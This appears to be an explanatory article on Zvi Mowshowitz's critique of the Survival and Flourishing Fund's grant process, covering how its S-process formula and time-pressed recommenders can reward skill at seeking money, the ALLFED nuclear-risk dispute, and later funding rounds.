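# Zvi Mowshowitz's warning about funding groups for their skill at raising money

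## What did Mowshowitz warn against?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, is mostly about artificial intelligence, though in 2021 it was mostly about Covid-19. In the second half of that year he was one of six people who evaluated applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gave away about $9.6 million on their advice. In December he published a post about the experience. One of his recurring worries in it is that people who give money to good causes end up rewarding skill at raising money rather than skill at the work itself.

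The phrase "beware polished pitches" is a later summary of that worry and does not appear in Mowshowitz's 2021 post. It merges his complaints there about three kinds of group: those that are good at asking for money, those that drift towards whatever funders will pay for, and those that only raise money or pass it on.

### The fund and the 2021 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports work on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing, much of it on the dangers of advanced AI and some on pandemics and nuclear war. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and their evaluation to help donors decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. According to Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Tallinn created SFF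 largely so that he would not have to make the funding decisions himself, could tell people so, and could stop wondering whether everyone he talked to wanted a donation.

Tallinn chooses recommenders to evaluate the applications. He picks them partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as wanting a variety of views and a mix of experienced recommenders and newcomers. Each recommender reads applications, talks to some of the applicants, and estimates how much good a group would do with its first dollar and with later ones. Mowshowitz (2024) explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge this by Tallinn's own charitable goals. A formula, the S-process, then turns their ratings into grants.

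Recommenders start from what applicants submit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) gave applicants one to three sentences for their plan to improve humanity's prospects and a page for their budget, and they attached a longer document about their history. They could also add up to three links that they thought the fund's advisers would find "legibly impressive". Here, something is legible if an outsider with little time can easily understand and judge it.

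The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists grants to 17 recipients totaling $9.609 million. Tallinn supplied $8.859 million, and the rest came from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and the Casey and Family Foundation. Three of the six recommenders agreed to be named publicly: Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the web forum LessWrong. The group held four long meetings, and Mowshowitz spent many more hours reading, doing research and on calls. He still thought this was far too little time for the sums involved, and wrote that some six- and seven-figure grants were based on very little evidence.

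The sums have since grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve recommenders, again including Mowshowitz. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $14–28 million in its main round and another $6–12 million in themed rounds, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

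Mowshowitz came to the job as a friendly critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. He has many friends in the movement but does not share its moral framework. SFF has no formal tie to EA, but he noted that most of the 2021 money went to groups with EA branding. He said at the outset that he was not claiming to have proved anything, and most of what follows is his impression of a single funding round.

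### Groups that are good at asking

Mowshowitz came closest to stating this warning outright when he discussed people who never apply for money. He listed knowing insiders among the things that help an applicant win funding, partly because it brings information. Someone who moves in the right circles will have heard of SFF, will know that applying is worth the trouble, and will have some idea of what improves the odds, while an outsider may know none of this. Mowshowitz thought that holding outsiders responsible for finding out would achieve nothing. It would only make the recommenders into a sort of venture capitalist for altruism, "giving out money to those who demonstrate skill at seeking money".

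The filter Mowshowitz had in mind acts before a recommender reads any applications, so ignoring good writing would not change it. Publicity might help, and one aim of the post was to encourage worthy groups to apply, which is why it lists ten points on what gets an applicant money. The other remedy is to seek out such groups.

Partway through, Mowshowitz realised he could also invite applicants, and he brought in Emergent Ventures India, a programme of grants to promising individuals under the economist Tyler Cowen. Its people were not EA insiders and did not use the movement's vocabulary, and it received $115,000. He also approached another economist, Robin Hanson, about prediction markets, but Hanson had nothing ready to fund and nobody to run it. This small trial of outreach suggests that at least one applicant he was keen to fund had not applied only because no one had asked. However,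 Mowshowitz guessed that the more familiar EA groups that stayed away mostly did so because they already had enough money.

The slogan is still partly justified. Mowshowitz said that rewarding money-seeking is a pattern that "generalizes quite far", and other parts of his post support this, though the problem in those parts is with the work itself rather than how anyone describes it.

### Groups that drift towards what funders pay for

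When the recommenders considered whether particular grants might do harm, they mostly asked whether the organisation would do something harmful with the money. Mowshowitz thought this too narrow, because a grant also changes everyone else's incentives. Funders who pay for "mostly worthless things that look right" will get more of them.

This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten groups have ten different ideas, and funders support the three whose output most resembles things they already know. Those three hire people and grow. Some of the other seven copy them and the rest close. After a few rounds of funding, the groups in the field are much alike. Mowshowitz included a version of this among the dangers of very large grants, warning that other organisations may lose sight of their missions in chasing them.

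He thought he could already see it in AI safety, which he considered by far the most important cause in the round. The field's growth was exposing it to the usual pressures that turn real work into imitation, and the problem offers few clear signs of progress. Many applicants seemed to him to be writing the same paper. In his parody of it, an AI is unsafe unless its builder presses a button marked "safety", pressing the button is costly, and two rival builders therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle in which each side gains by letting the other bear the cost. The paper then calls for something to be done, perhaps regulation. He also criticized "field building" that gets more people to put AI safety in their job descriptions without any plausible effect on how safe AI is.

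Mowshowitz did not entirely dismiss the possibility that officials start to listen only once someone has written the correct paper in the correct tone twenty times, for twenty different audiences. But he expected nothing meaningful to come of it. He advised donors to check whether a group that claims to help with AI safety is actually doing something useful.

It's hard to tell how fair Mowshowitz was, because he named none of the groups, so readers can't check his charge against the papers. He was short of time, did not want a hasty verdict to spread from donor to donor, and admitted that lumping the groups together would be unfair to some.

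Mowshowitz was excited to fund the Topos Institute, whose mathematicians were working on the hard problems they thought most important. He would have chosen many of the details differently, and they did not share his view of the danger from AI. Topos applied late and received $450,000. Part of his confidence came from asking around, and everyone he asked vouched for them. Asking around is a better test than how a paper looks, but a group without connections would find it hard to pass.

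### Groups whose work is raising or passing on money

Mowshowitz was most critical of proposals to gain money or influence. He thought people should be deeply sceptical whenever the answer to "what would do the most good?" is more money or power for people like themselves, and only slightly less sceptical when the answer is to build a community of such people. People have obvious motives for believing in these plans, whether or not they notice those motives, so their belief is weak evidence that the plans would do good.

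He did not treat the principle as a ban. SFF gave $885,000 to Alpenglow, a project that sought access to powerful people. He thought the amount was too high, but he regarded Alpenglow as the best case of its type, with solid evidence that the access was real and that the people using it would use it well.

Regranting, which means giving money to a group that will pass it on as grants to others, took a bigger share. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund together received $2.116 million, or 22% of the round. The argument for them was that they could use cheaper labour, make smaller grants, and find things the recommenders had no time to evaluate. Mowshowitz gave this some weight, but objected that a process like SFF's ought to choose better than the funds it was paying to choose. He also warned that when EA funds give to other EA funds whose purpose is to expand EA, the money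 may just circulate among them. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants looked reasonable to him, which bothered him because the fund might have been aiming to look reasonable. He was less sure about the EA Infrastructure Fund. A question he asked at one of the meetings had led a colleague to support it so generously, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong about it, because he thinks funding individuals is excellent if done well.

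Two applicants went further and proposed to spend grant money on raising more money. One wanted to persuade company founders to pledge part of their wealth, and the other wanted to target heirs to fortunes. Mowshowitz called these pyramid schemes. He argued that EA already had billions available but lacked good ways to spend them. He also argued that advising the rich attracts people who want power, or makes them want it over time. Even an adviser with good intentions would have limited influence over a donor, so most of the money would go to causes that don't matter, and most of the remainder to fake versions of causes that do. He expected the plans to do harm on balance because so much money would reward imitations.

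SFF funded neither plan, but Mowshowitz did not believe that he had won the argument. Reviewing the other recommenders' comments, he found that most of them had not shared his concerns. He thought they had rejected the plans on practical grounds, because the plans did not look profitable enough. He was happy with the result but sad about how the group had reached it. This is one participant's view of his colleagues' motives, and three of those colleagues are anonymous. If he read them correctly, though, SFF might well have funded a similar plan with a better forecast.

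In a comment under the post, he said he worried much less about people who make money by building something useful than about organisations that exist to extract it. He was optimistic about Sam Bankman-Fried, who had quickly made a fortune with a cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The distinction still seems sound to me, as it would to most donors, but it is hard to apply from the outside.

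Mowshowitz (2024) was still uneasy about fundraising in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, where he discussed Longview Philanthropy. The group advises and runs conferences for people who donate more than $1 million a year, and it was seeking money for the conferences. He wondered why an organisation with such wealthy guests could not cover its own costs. He wrote that he was "always nervous about giving money to those who focus on getting others" to give, and referred readers to his earlier comments. Yet he listed Longview among the groups worth considering, at his lowest level of confidence, and presumed that it did multiply donations. By then he had far more good applicants than he could fund, so the 2021 argument that money was plentiful was much weaker. His nervousness evidently had other causes, probably his view of what the pursuit of money does to people.

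Mowshowitz softened somewhat on regranting. In both 2024 and 2025, he thought regranting groups were clearly the wrong choice for an SFF recommender, who could fund good projects directly, but a reasonable choice for a small donor without time for research. One advantage he saw was that donors who give through a regranter don't have to listen to pitches.

### Well-written applications

Before discussing individual groups in the 2021 post, Mowshowitz mentioned a fear that if a funder reveals too much about how it chooses, applicants may fake whatever it is looking for, but he published his account anyway. This fear is the nearest thing in the full text to a rule to mark down a well-written application, and the post contains no such rule.

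When he did comment on how applicants presented themselves, he made different points. He was grateful that the hopeless applications were easy to spot, because he could dismiss them quickly. He also warmly praised the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with better laws, for a call that went badly as a pitch. He had let slip which answers he was hoping for, and its staff told him that they did not do that sort of work. SFF's list of grants for the round does not include the institute.

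## How can a grant process reward skill at raising money?

Outsiders who never apply are only part of the problem, because the evaluation itself can also favour good fundraisers. Mowshowitz, in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, praised the other recommenders for their effort and good faith. He also listed ten things that would get an applicant more money under similar conditions:

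1. Apply at all.
2. Ask for a lot of money.
3. Make a credible case for being able to use it.
4. Be legible, with a familiar kind of story about how the work does good.
5. Look competent enough to carry out the plan.
6. Look committed enough to the right causes.
7. Know insiders, but not so well that they have to step aside.
8. Avoid obvious risks of doing harm.
9. Avoid associations that make people uncomfortable.
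10. Don't get caught lying.

Mowshowitz was describing what worked, and said these were not the ten things he would prefer applicants to do. The second and third points come mostly from the arithmetic of the S-process, and most of the others come from how busy people judge strangers.

### From ratings to grants

The "S" stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that the software lets funders and recommenders see where the money would go under many ways of delegating the decisions.

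The 2021 recommenders began by looking through the list of applications and declaring conflicts of interest, which the group then voted on. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it. Everyone first rated the applications and then argued about the ratings in meetings, where the software picked out disagreements worth discussing. They could change their ratings until late in the third meeting.

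The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct, and the largest share was about twice the smallest. The software then took turns for the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 of one recommender's share to the applicant who would do the most good with it according to that recommender's ratings. Each grant lowered the value of giving the same applicant more, so the money spread out. Recommenders could also rate an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

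No step required a majority. This protects unusual projects that a committee would vote down, but it also means an applicant has to win over only one person in six. The AI Objectives Institute received $485,000 although Mowshowitz strongly objected and thought its work would do harm.

The same rule favours optimistic estimates of how much a group can spend. Several recommenders wanted to fund the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people after a nuclear war. Each had a different estimate of how much it could use, and Mowshowitz noted that it got the largest. ALLFED received $979,000. Some estimates of a group's capacity will be too high and others too low, and a rule that follows the highest one favours overestimates, which benefit the applicant.

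### The reward for asking for more

Recommenders had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how much the line between them curved. The line was straight by default, so if a recommender thought a group could use up to $1 million, the software treated the dollar after the first $500,000 as half as valuable as the first.

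Call the value of the first dollar v and the last useful dollar M. After the group has received x dollars, the next one is worth v(1 − x/M). The recommender's money keeps going to the group until the next dollar would do as much good elsewhere. If a dollar elsewhere is worth c, the grant is

M(1 − c/v)

Suppose v is 10 and c is 5. A group that claims it can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it claims $400,000 and the recommender believes the claim, the group gets $200,000, though it is no better than before. The formula simplifies the real process, in which six recommenders had separate budgets and could replace the straight line with a curve, and the value of money elsewhere changed as the turns went on.

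Mowshowitz described the same effect with an imaginary charity, GoodCause, which can use $200,000 and has no plans for more. A recommender who enters $200,000 as the limit will end up giving it less. But if GoodCause makes up a use for more money, even just not having to raise funds next year, the recommender can enter $400,000, and GoodCause has a good chance of getting at least the $200,000 it needs. The recommender could also solve the problem by bending the line sharply, but Mowshowitz thought this a rather dishonest hack for anyone who took the ratings seriously. He understood why the designers had limited the choice of curves, since the limits forced recommenders to be consistent and corrected some of their instincts.

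Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians he was keen to fund. He blamed the default curves and the fact that Topos had asked for only a reasonable amount.

High ratings can't make up for a modest request. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would differ between applicants by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered numbers like that, and most recommenders in effect ranked the applicants. Bolder ratings would have changed grant sizes less than one might expect under the formula. With c still at 5, a group that asks for $200,000 and whose first dollar is worth 1,000 gets $199,000. The mediocre group that claimed $400,000 gets $200,000. The excellent group's grant is about right, because it covers nearly all the group can use. The error is the extra $100,000 that the mediocre group got by exaggerating.

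Groups that raise money this way also face pressure to spend it. Mowshowitz compared grantees to government departments that make sure to spend their whole budget every year. Donors may lose the habit of giving to a charity that saves its grant, and a charity that spends the money and grows can cite its size the next time it asks. He saw strong incentives for groups to expand beyond what they could do well, and few to stay small or to close once the job was done. The recommenders told some groups not to hurry to spend their grants, but he had no idea whether this would help, because a group might still expect spending the money to bring in similar grants from other donors.

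A later addition to the S-process rewards fundraising more directly. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) let applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only as other donors give. SFF reports that its algorithm raised the ratings of applicants who chose this, because it counted the good that the outside money would do. Matching pledges were about $9.7 million of that year's $34.33 million total. SFF's aim of making groups less dependent on a single donor is sensible, but groups that are good at finding other donors have the most to gain from the offer.

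### Looking like a safe choice

The rest of the list mostly concerns how an applicant looks to the recommenders. A legible story made a large difference. When a group offered a standard account of its impact, such as writing AI policy papers, Mowshowitz sensed a reaction along the lines of "that's something that does something, I guess". Vague promises to gain influence, raise money or make grants to others had a similar effect. He found it odd that influence counted as a legible result, since nobody could be sure it would lead to anything. He thought EA's conventional wisdom about which activities count was suspiciously favorable to those that increase EA's own influence.

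Reputation did more to lose groups money than to win it. One vague sentence doubting a group's ability to carry out its plans could seriously hurt it. That encourages groups to collect small, concrete successes, though Mowshowitz thought the projects most worth trying will probably fail, and that their value lies in how large the benefit would be if they succeeded. He compared this to academia, where a string of modest results makes someone look reliable, but people suspect something is wrong with a person who has tried two or three very ambitious projects and has nothing to show for them.

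Ties to insiders also helped because a recommender who knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, could skip hours of checking. Groups with a credible EA label got the benefit of the doubt, because people expected them to know the rules and avoid embarrassment. But the group decided that Mowshowitz's ties to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, were a conflict of interest, and he believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

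Visible risk counted much more heavily against an applicant than a lack of ambition did, even though important projects nearly always carry some risk. Recommenders would often decide that a cheap project might not achieve much but was unlikely to hurt anyone, so they might as well fund it. Groups also did better if nobody complained loudly about them, which Mowshowitz considered a useful filter against bad actors but a poor system of justice.

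The tenth point defends honesty, but applying it to ALLFED was complicated. By Mowshowitz's account, the group had averaged a range of estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war without adjusting for the years in which no such war happened, and did not change the figure when someone objected. ALLFED lost some money as a result, but he kept the penalty moderate, partly because his own calculation still strongly favoured the grant and partly because he blamed the funders. By asking for numerical estimates of impact, they were in effect telling applicants to "find the way to write down the highest possible number". ALLFED corrected the estimate after several hours on the phone with him, and he was satisfied that it had acted in good faith.

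Several of these tests are reasonable, since a donor should care whether a group is competent and whether it might do harm. But a recommender with little time relies on signs that a group is competent and safe, and an applicant who knows which signs matter can supply them.

### How little time recommenders have

In 2021 recommenders investigated only some of the applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. For the rest they relied on what they already thought or had heard, which was quick and often the only information they had. Those impressions can reinforce themselves, because one funder's approval makes the next funder more comfortable, and the second grant then looks like further evidence for the applicant.

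The workload has since grown. In 2024 Mowshowitz had well over 100 charities to assess and compared the job to blitz chess. He read most applications once, looked at a few of the links, and moved on if he doubted the group would meet his bar. Even a promising applicant usually got no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone.

There were about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. One of that year's recommenders complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the promised commitment of 30 hours was far too short. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, or roughly 20 seconds apiece. The recommender read no application in full, and colleagues often worked from AI summaries. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to skim everything but form opinions on only 50 proposals. Spending all 30 hours on those 50 would have allowed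 36 minutes each and left no time for meetings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that he had sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt very short of time.

The same critic found that the curves could misstate what people believed. An experienced recommender had entered ratings under which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them when challenged. Another recommender, who thought the example might refer to them, said the figures had made more sense in context. Either way, if nobody had had time to question that number, it could have capped every large grant from that recommender.

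### Too Much Money

Mowshowitz also attributed the easy grants of 2021 to what he called "Too Much Money". He took the phrase from the poker player Antonio Esfandiari, who won so much that money lost its meaning for him away from the table. A charity or fund has too much money when it has more than it knows how to use.

According to Mowshowitz, SFF was in this position. Any one recommender in control of the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, and the group came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's choices. He attributed the surplus mainly to cryptocurrency, which had made several large donors rich. It was a surplus only relative to existing charities that fitted EA's usual causes, since he could think of far more expensive uses for the money, such as buying Twitter.

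A small donor looks for the best group, but a fund with money left over only needs a grant to be better than doing nothing. Mowshowitz described the resulting process as mostly pass or fail. Once an applicant had passed a series of filters, the size of its grant could depend more on how much it said it could spend than on how good it was.

The earlier formula gives the same result. Take three groups that each claim they can use $200,000, and compare their grants when other uses of the money are poor (c = 1) and when they are good (c = 8):

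| Value of the group's first dollar | Grant when money is plentiful (c = 1) | Grant when money is scarce (c = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $160,000 | $0 |
| 10 | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $190,000 | $120,000 |

The best group gets only slightly more than the worst when money is plentiful, but when money is scarce, the differences are large and the worst group gets nothing.

Scarcity does not remove the reward for exaggeration, though. In either column, a group that doubles its claimed capacity doubles its grant as long as c stays the same. In 2021 the extra money came largely out of what the fund would otherwise have saved. When there is nothing left to save, it comes from other groups. Suppose two identical groups share a fixed $200,000. If both are honest about their capacity, each gets $100,000. If one doubles its claim, it gets about $133,000 and the other gets about $67,000. If both double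 their claims, each gets $100,000 again, so a group has to exaggerate as much as the others to avoid losing out. By 2024 SFF had adopted more flexible curves that made exaggeration easier to resist.

### From surplus to shortage, and perhaps back

When Mowshowitz returned as a recommender in 2024, the surplus had gone. The fund itself had not become poorer. The following totals for its grant rounds come mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with 2025 and 2026 from its separate announcements for those years:

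| Year | Total for SFF's grant rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million, including $9.6 million organised by Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $20–40 million (estimate) |

The demand for money had grown faster. Mowshowitz found that applications had more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, that their quality was consistently higher, and that nearly every group wanted to expand. Other major funders had withdrawn from whole areas, and FTX's collapse had wiped out grants that its foundation had promised to EA-aligned groups. In 2025 SFF published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of grants that its recommenders would have made with more money. Mowshowitz said he would happily have seen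 his choices in the 2026 round receive vastly more than it had to give.

The pass-or-fail part of his argument therefore describes 2021 much better than the years since. In 2024 a group had to excite him, and he knew he could not fund every group that did. Groups were still under pressure to look good at first glance, perhaps more than before, because he spent little further time on any group that did not quickly give him a reason to be excited. A grant to a weak group also did more harm in 2024, because it took money from a good one, whereas in 2021 it mostly used up savings.

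The surplus may return on a much larger scale. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation of $380 billion and an estimate that each founder owns about 1.8%. That is more than a thousand times what SFF recommended in 2025. Other employees have also made pledges. Manifund & Lightcone Infrastructure (2026), who run a programme for new companies, also expected "vast torrents" of money from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI.

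Much of this money may arrive late or go to other causes. The founders' wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Transformer notes that newly rich people often give little at first and that some of the money will probably go to global health or politics. The sums already on offer are far smaller. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round of his new funding platform, with recommendations due by October 22.

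The prospect both encouraged and worried Mowshowitz. He expected the new donors to be busy people with expertise in other fields, and thought that by default they would put much of their money into safe, legible choices and miss small or strange ones. Even a small fraction of the pledged billions could bring back the easy grants of 2021, with far more applicants competing for the attention of evaluators already short of time.

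## How did applicants and funders respond?

### Early objections

Some of the first replies on LessWrong were about Mowshowitz's attack on plans to gain money and influence. One reader liked the 2021 post but hesitated over his verdict on the two groups that wanted to raise money from founders and heirs. Many entrepreneurs the reader knew had first sought wealth or influence because otherwise nobody would listen to them or fund their projects. Elon Musk was arguably better off for having started with less ambitious companies such as PayPal, since investors might not have backed a younger Musk to build rockets. The reader agreed that EA had too little idea of what was useful and wanted it to put more effort into finding out.

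Mowshowitz replied that the pursuit of money changes people. He argued that even someone who founds a useful company with good intentions will, by default, end up unable to use the money as planned, because they now believe that success depends on other motives. The Musk example doesn't settle this, since Mowshowitz objected mainly to groups that only collect money, and PayPal sold a useful service. Neither Mowshowitz nor the person he was answering offered much beyond examples and intuition on whether asking for money corrupts people. Mowshowitz admitted that his intuitions were hard to share, even after writing a book-length series of posts about some of them.

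Another reader objected to his tone, saying that words like "deeply wrong" and "horrifying" made it hard to remember that EA might still be unusually good compared with the alternatives. Mowshowitz answered that both could be true, just as someone can admire America's National Football League and think it handles concussions terribly.

A student who ran a college EA group asked Mowshowitz to spell out his disagreements with the movement's main organisations. He had left them out so that readers would reason from the information and reach their own conclusions. The student replied that people who knew no one in EA outside their university didn't have enough information to do that. This was a fair point, since Mowshowitz had worried so much in the post about how little outsiders know.

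### ALLFED and the odds of nuclear war

The most technical reply came from ALLFED, the emergency-food group that had lost some funding over its estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war. The argument was about how to count the 76 years without a nuclear war since 1945.

The complaint was that ALLFED had averaged a range of survey estimates without allowing for the long peace, which is evidence against the higher ones. Suppose half the answers in a survey put the yearly chance of war at 3% and half put it at 0.1%, for an average of 1.55%. The chance of getting through 76 years without a war would be about 10% if the higher figure were right and about 93% if the lower one were. The peaceful years favour the lower figure by more than nine to one, so the average should fall to about 0.4%.

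ALLFED said it had instead relied on a fault tree analysis, which breaks an accident down into steps and estimates the probability of each. The analysis covered inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack and "retaliates". The steps included officials treating a false alarm as a likely missile attack and leaders then deciding to launch.

The historical record contained effectively no cases of either step. The analysts therefore began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then updated on the number of times the step could have happened but did not. After n such occasions, the average of the updated probabilities is

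1/(n + 2)

With 50 occasions, for example, the estimate would be 1/52, or about 1.9%. ALLFED argued that this method already accounted for the peaceful years, so adjusting the final figure for them would count the same evidence twice.

One of its co-authors had also built a separate model that started from a high estimate and adjusted it downwards, and the results were similar. The fault tree left out deliberate attacks, accidental explosions that escalate, and wars involving China, all of which would raise the total. ALLFED said its conclusion would change only if the three to five most important inputs were all near the pessimistic end of their ranges.

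If ALLFED described its method correctly, the complaint about averaging did not apply. But the data in the fault tree analysis stopped before 2021, so it left out the peaceful years since. ALLFED later updated the model for those years and also lowered its estimate for future years. To avoid overclaiming, it added nothing for deliberate war between the United States and Russia or for conflict with China. In the revised model, work on emergency foods was still highly competitive with work on AI safety. Mowshowitz added a postscript to his post.

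The correction thus made little difference to ALLFED's case for funding, at least by its own model, but it shows how much a single figure in an application can depend on judgment. ALLFED chose a cautious estimate after a challenge from a recommender who spent hours on the question, and applicants have less reason to be cautious when nobody checks their figures.

### Advice for outsiders

Mowshowitz wanted more people to apply, so when applications for the next round opened, he wrote a guide for charities, especially those with few ties to EA or to the community around LessWrong. Even among charities that had applied, most of those he had talked to were deeply confused about what SFF wanted to hear.

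He was not a recommender in that round, but he had $200,000 to give out in speculation grants, which are quick early grants made by people who each get a budget from SFF. He invited readers to pitch to him in the comments and offered to estimate their chances.

Much of his advice was meant to save applicants work. SFF told applicants on its form that budgets did not need much detail, and he advised them to believe this, since a recommender who wanted more could ask. He also told them to focus on their best story about how the work would do good, because one excited recommender was enough. As evidence, they should offer their best paper or software, or name people they had helped who went on to achieve something.

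The form asked for two sums, a base request and a maximum. Mowshowitz thought the base request should cover the main plan comfortably, and could go up to about $1.5 million if the plan needed it. He thought the maximum should be enough for a group to stop worrying about money for a while, but not so much that it felt pushed to spend too fast. He said that bigger requests tended to bring bigger grants, though an implausible figure would count against the applicant.

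Mowshowitz had complained that funders reward skill at seeking money, and his guide now taught people to seek it. Some of its advice does discourage empty presentation. He told applicants to give their real reasons even if these sounded weird, and not to twist a project to fit a familiar category. He also warned them not to repeat the mistake of one charity, which had described a dull project it could certainly finish instead of the exciting one he would have cared about.

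Other parts of his advice are harder to reconcile with his warning. He advised a charity that works on a short-term problem, such as poverty, to set aside its main motivation and ask whether the work was also worth doing for the long term. He thought the honest answer was often yes. But the recommender would still be reading a case that the charity had put together for this particular fund.

The guide makes most sense as an answer to Mowshowitz's worry about outsiders. Insiders already knew that large requests worked, and they lose that advantage once everyone knows it. But recommenders then have to allow for everyone following the same advice.

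### The 2024 round

Mowshowitz had to make that allowance himself when he returned as a recommender in 2024. He saw many groups ask for far more than they had ever spent and tell safe, familiar stories of the sort he had described three years earlier. He joked that he was facing the consequences of his own actions, but he did not regret publishing his posts. It is hard to know how much they influenced applicants. Many would probably have asked for more anyway, because other funders had gone and most groups wanted to grow.

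Mowshowitz went through the applications once just to judge whether each request was a reasonable size for the group. He tried to reward modest requests and not aggressive ones. He also considered whether a group wanted all or only part of its funding from SFF, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the group planned to grow faster than was wise.

A change to the software made this much easier. Instead of using the three settings of 2021, recommenders could now describe the value of money with a series of straight lines. Suppose a group has an excellent use for $100,000 and little use for more, its first dollar is worth 10, and a dollar elsewhere is worth 5. Under the old default, the group would get $50,000 if it asked for $100,000, but $250,000 if it asked for $500,000 and the recommender accepted that figure. With the new curves, the recommender can value each of the first 100,000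 dollars at 10 and every later dollar at 1, so the group gets $100,000 either way.

SFF was already planning more flexible curves when Mowshowitz published his 2021 post, which mentioned the coming update. He guessed that asking for more money still helped applicants on average in 2024, though less than before, and he knew of at least one recommender with whom it had backfired.

By then, an application normally needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to enter the main round, unless a recommender specifically asked to consider it. Mowshowitz thought this filter greatly raised the average quality of what he read. The rule was still in place in 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so it does not show how many applicants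 failed to get a speculation grant.

The filter has a drawback for unusual projects. People who make speculation grants get their money back, or more, if the recommenders later rate those grants highly. By the time he wrote his guide, Mowshowitz had noticed that he had to set a higher bar for a speculation grant than he would have as a recommender if he didn't expect others to agree with him. For example, he was keen on shared workspaces for people doing important work but thought he would struggle to justify a speculation grant for one.

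In the comments on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, someone familiar with the S-process software acknowledged the same incentive but pointed out that these grantmakers don't know who the recommenders will be. It also helps that an applicant can get into the round by convincing a single grantmaker. Even so, a scheme that rewards people for predicting what others will like probably gives some advantage to projects that are easy to explain.

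As a recommender, Mowshowitz tried to offset the advantage of groups skilled at raising money by giving higher ratings to those he thought other funders would find hard to understand. He thought METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, did excellent work, but everyone knew that, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. He valued a small grant to METR as an endorsement and kept most of his money for groups with fewer other sources of funding. He also marked down programmes that recruit talent and groups that mainly support other groups, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them.

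He did not think he had solved the problem of outsiders. He was most confident about an applicant when someone he trusted vouched for it or when he could check its work, and he knew that relying on people he trusted favoured insiders. He apologised to good projects that he might have funded with more time to investigate.

### Other funders

Few other funders have addressed Mowshowitz's warning directly, but people make similar complaints about them. *An Opinionated Review* criticises Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, for relying too much on easily recognised signs that an applicant deserves money and for passing over strange projects that could matter a great deal. Its writer had kept a list of AI safety funders for several years and had helped groups raise about $2 million. The review recommends hiring people who can judge theoretical research on its technical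 merits instead of going by credentials.

This is close to what Mowshowitz said about AI safety in 2021. But the reviewer also has firm views about which research could make a superintelligent AI safe, and thinks that much of what Open Philanthropy funds could not. A grantmaker who disagrees might choose the same projects after judging them carefully on their merits. The reviewer later had a call with a grantmaker and thought it helped both of them understand where they disagreed.

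Manifund is a website where projects seek money in public and selected people, called regrantors, have budgets to give away. The reviewer thought Manifund had chosen some regrantors for their high profile, without enough regard for how well they understood the risks from AI. A member of Manifund's team disagreed about particular people and asked the reviewer to judge regrantors by their grants "rather than their vibe". That is a sensible standard, though at least one of the people in dispute had not yet made a grant. The team member agreed that regrantors were less active than they should be. The reviewer also complained that applicants might never hear from anyone with a budget and would then have to find a regrantor themselves.

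The reviewer also complained that outsiders could not tell how Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and made Mowshowitz nervous, was using its influence. A Longview grantmaker agreed that the public evidence for the usefulness of the group's work wasn't great, and offered to share much more with anyone strongly considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety. The reviewer replied that people who send donors to Longview need that evidence too, and often don't know in advance that they will have the chance to advise someone rich.

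### What applying is like

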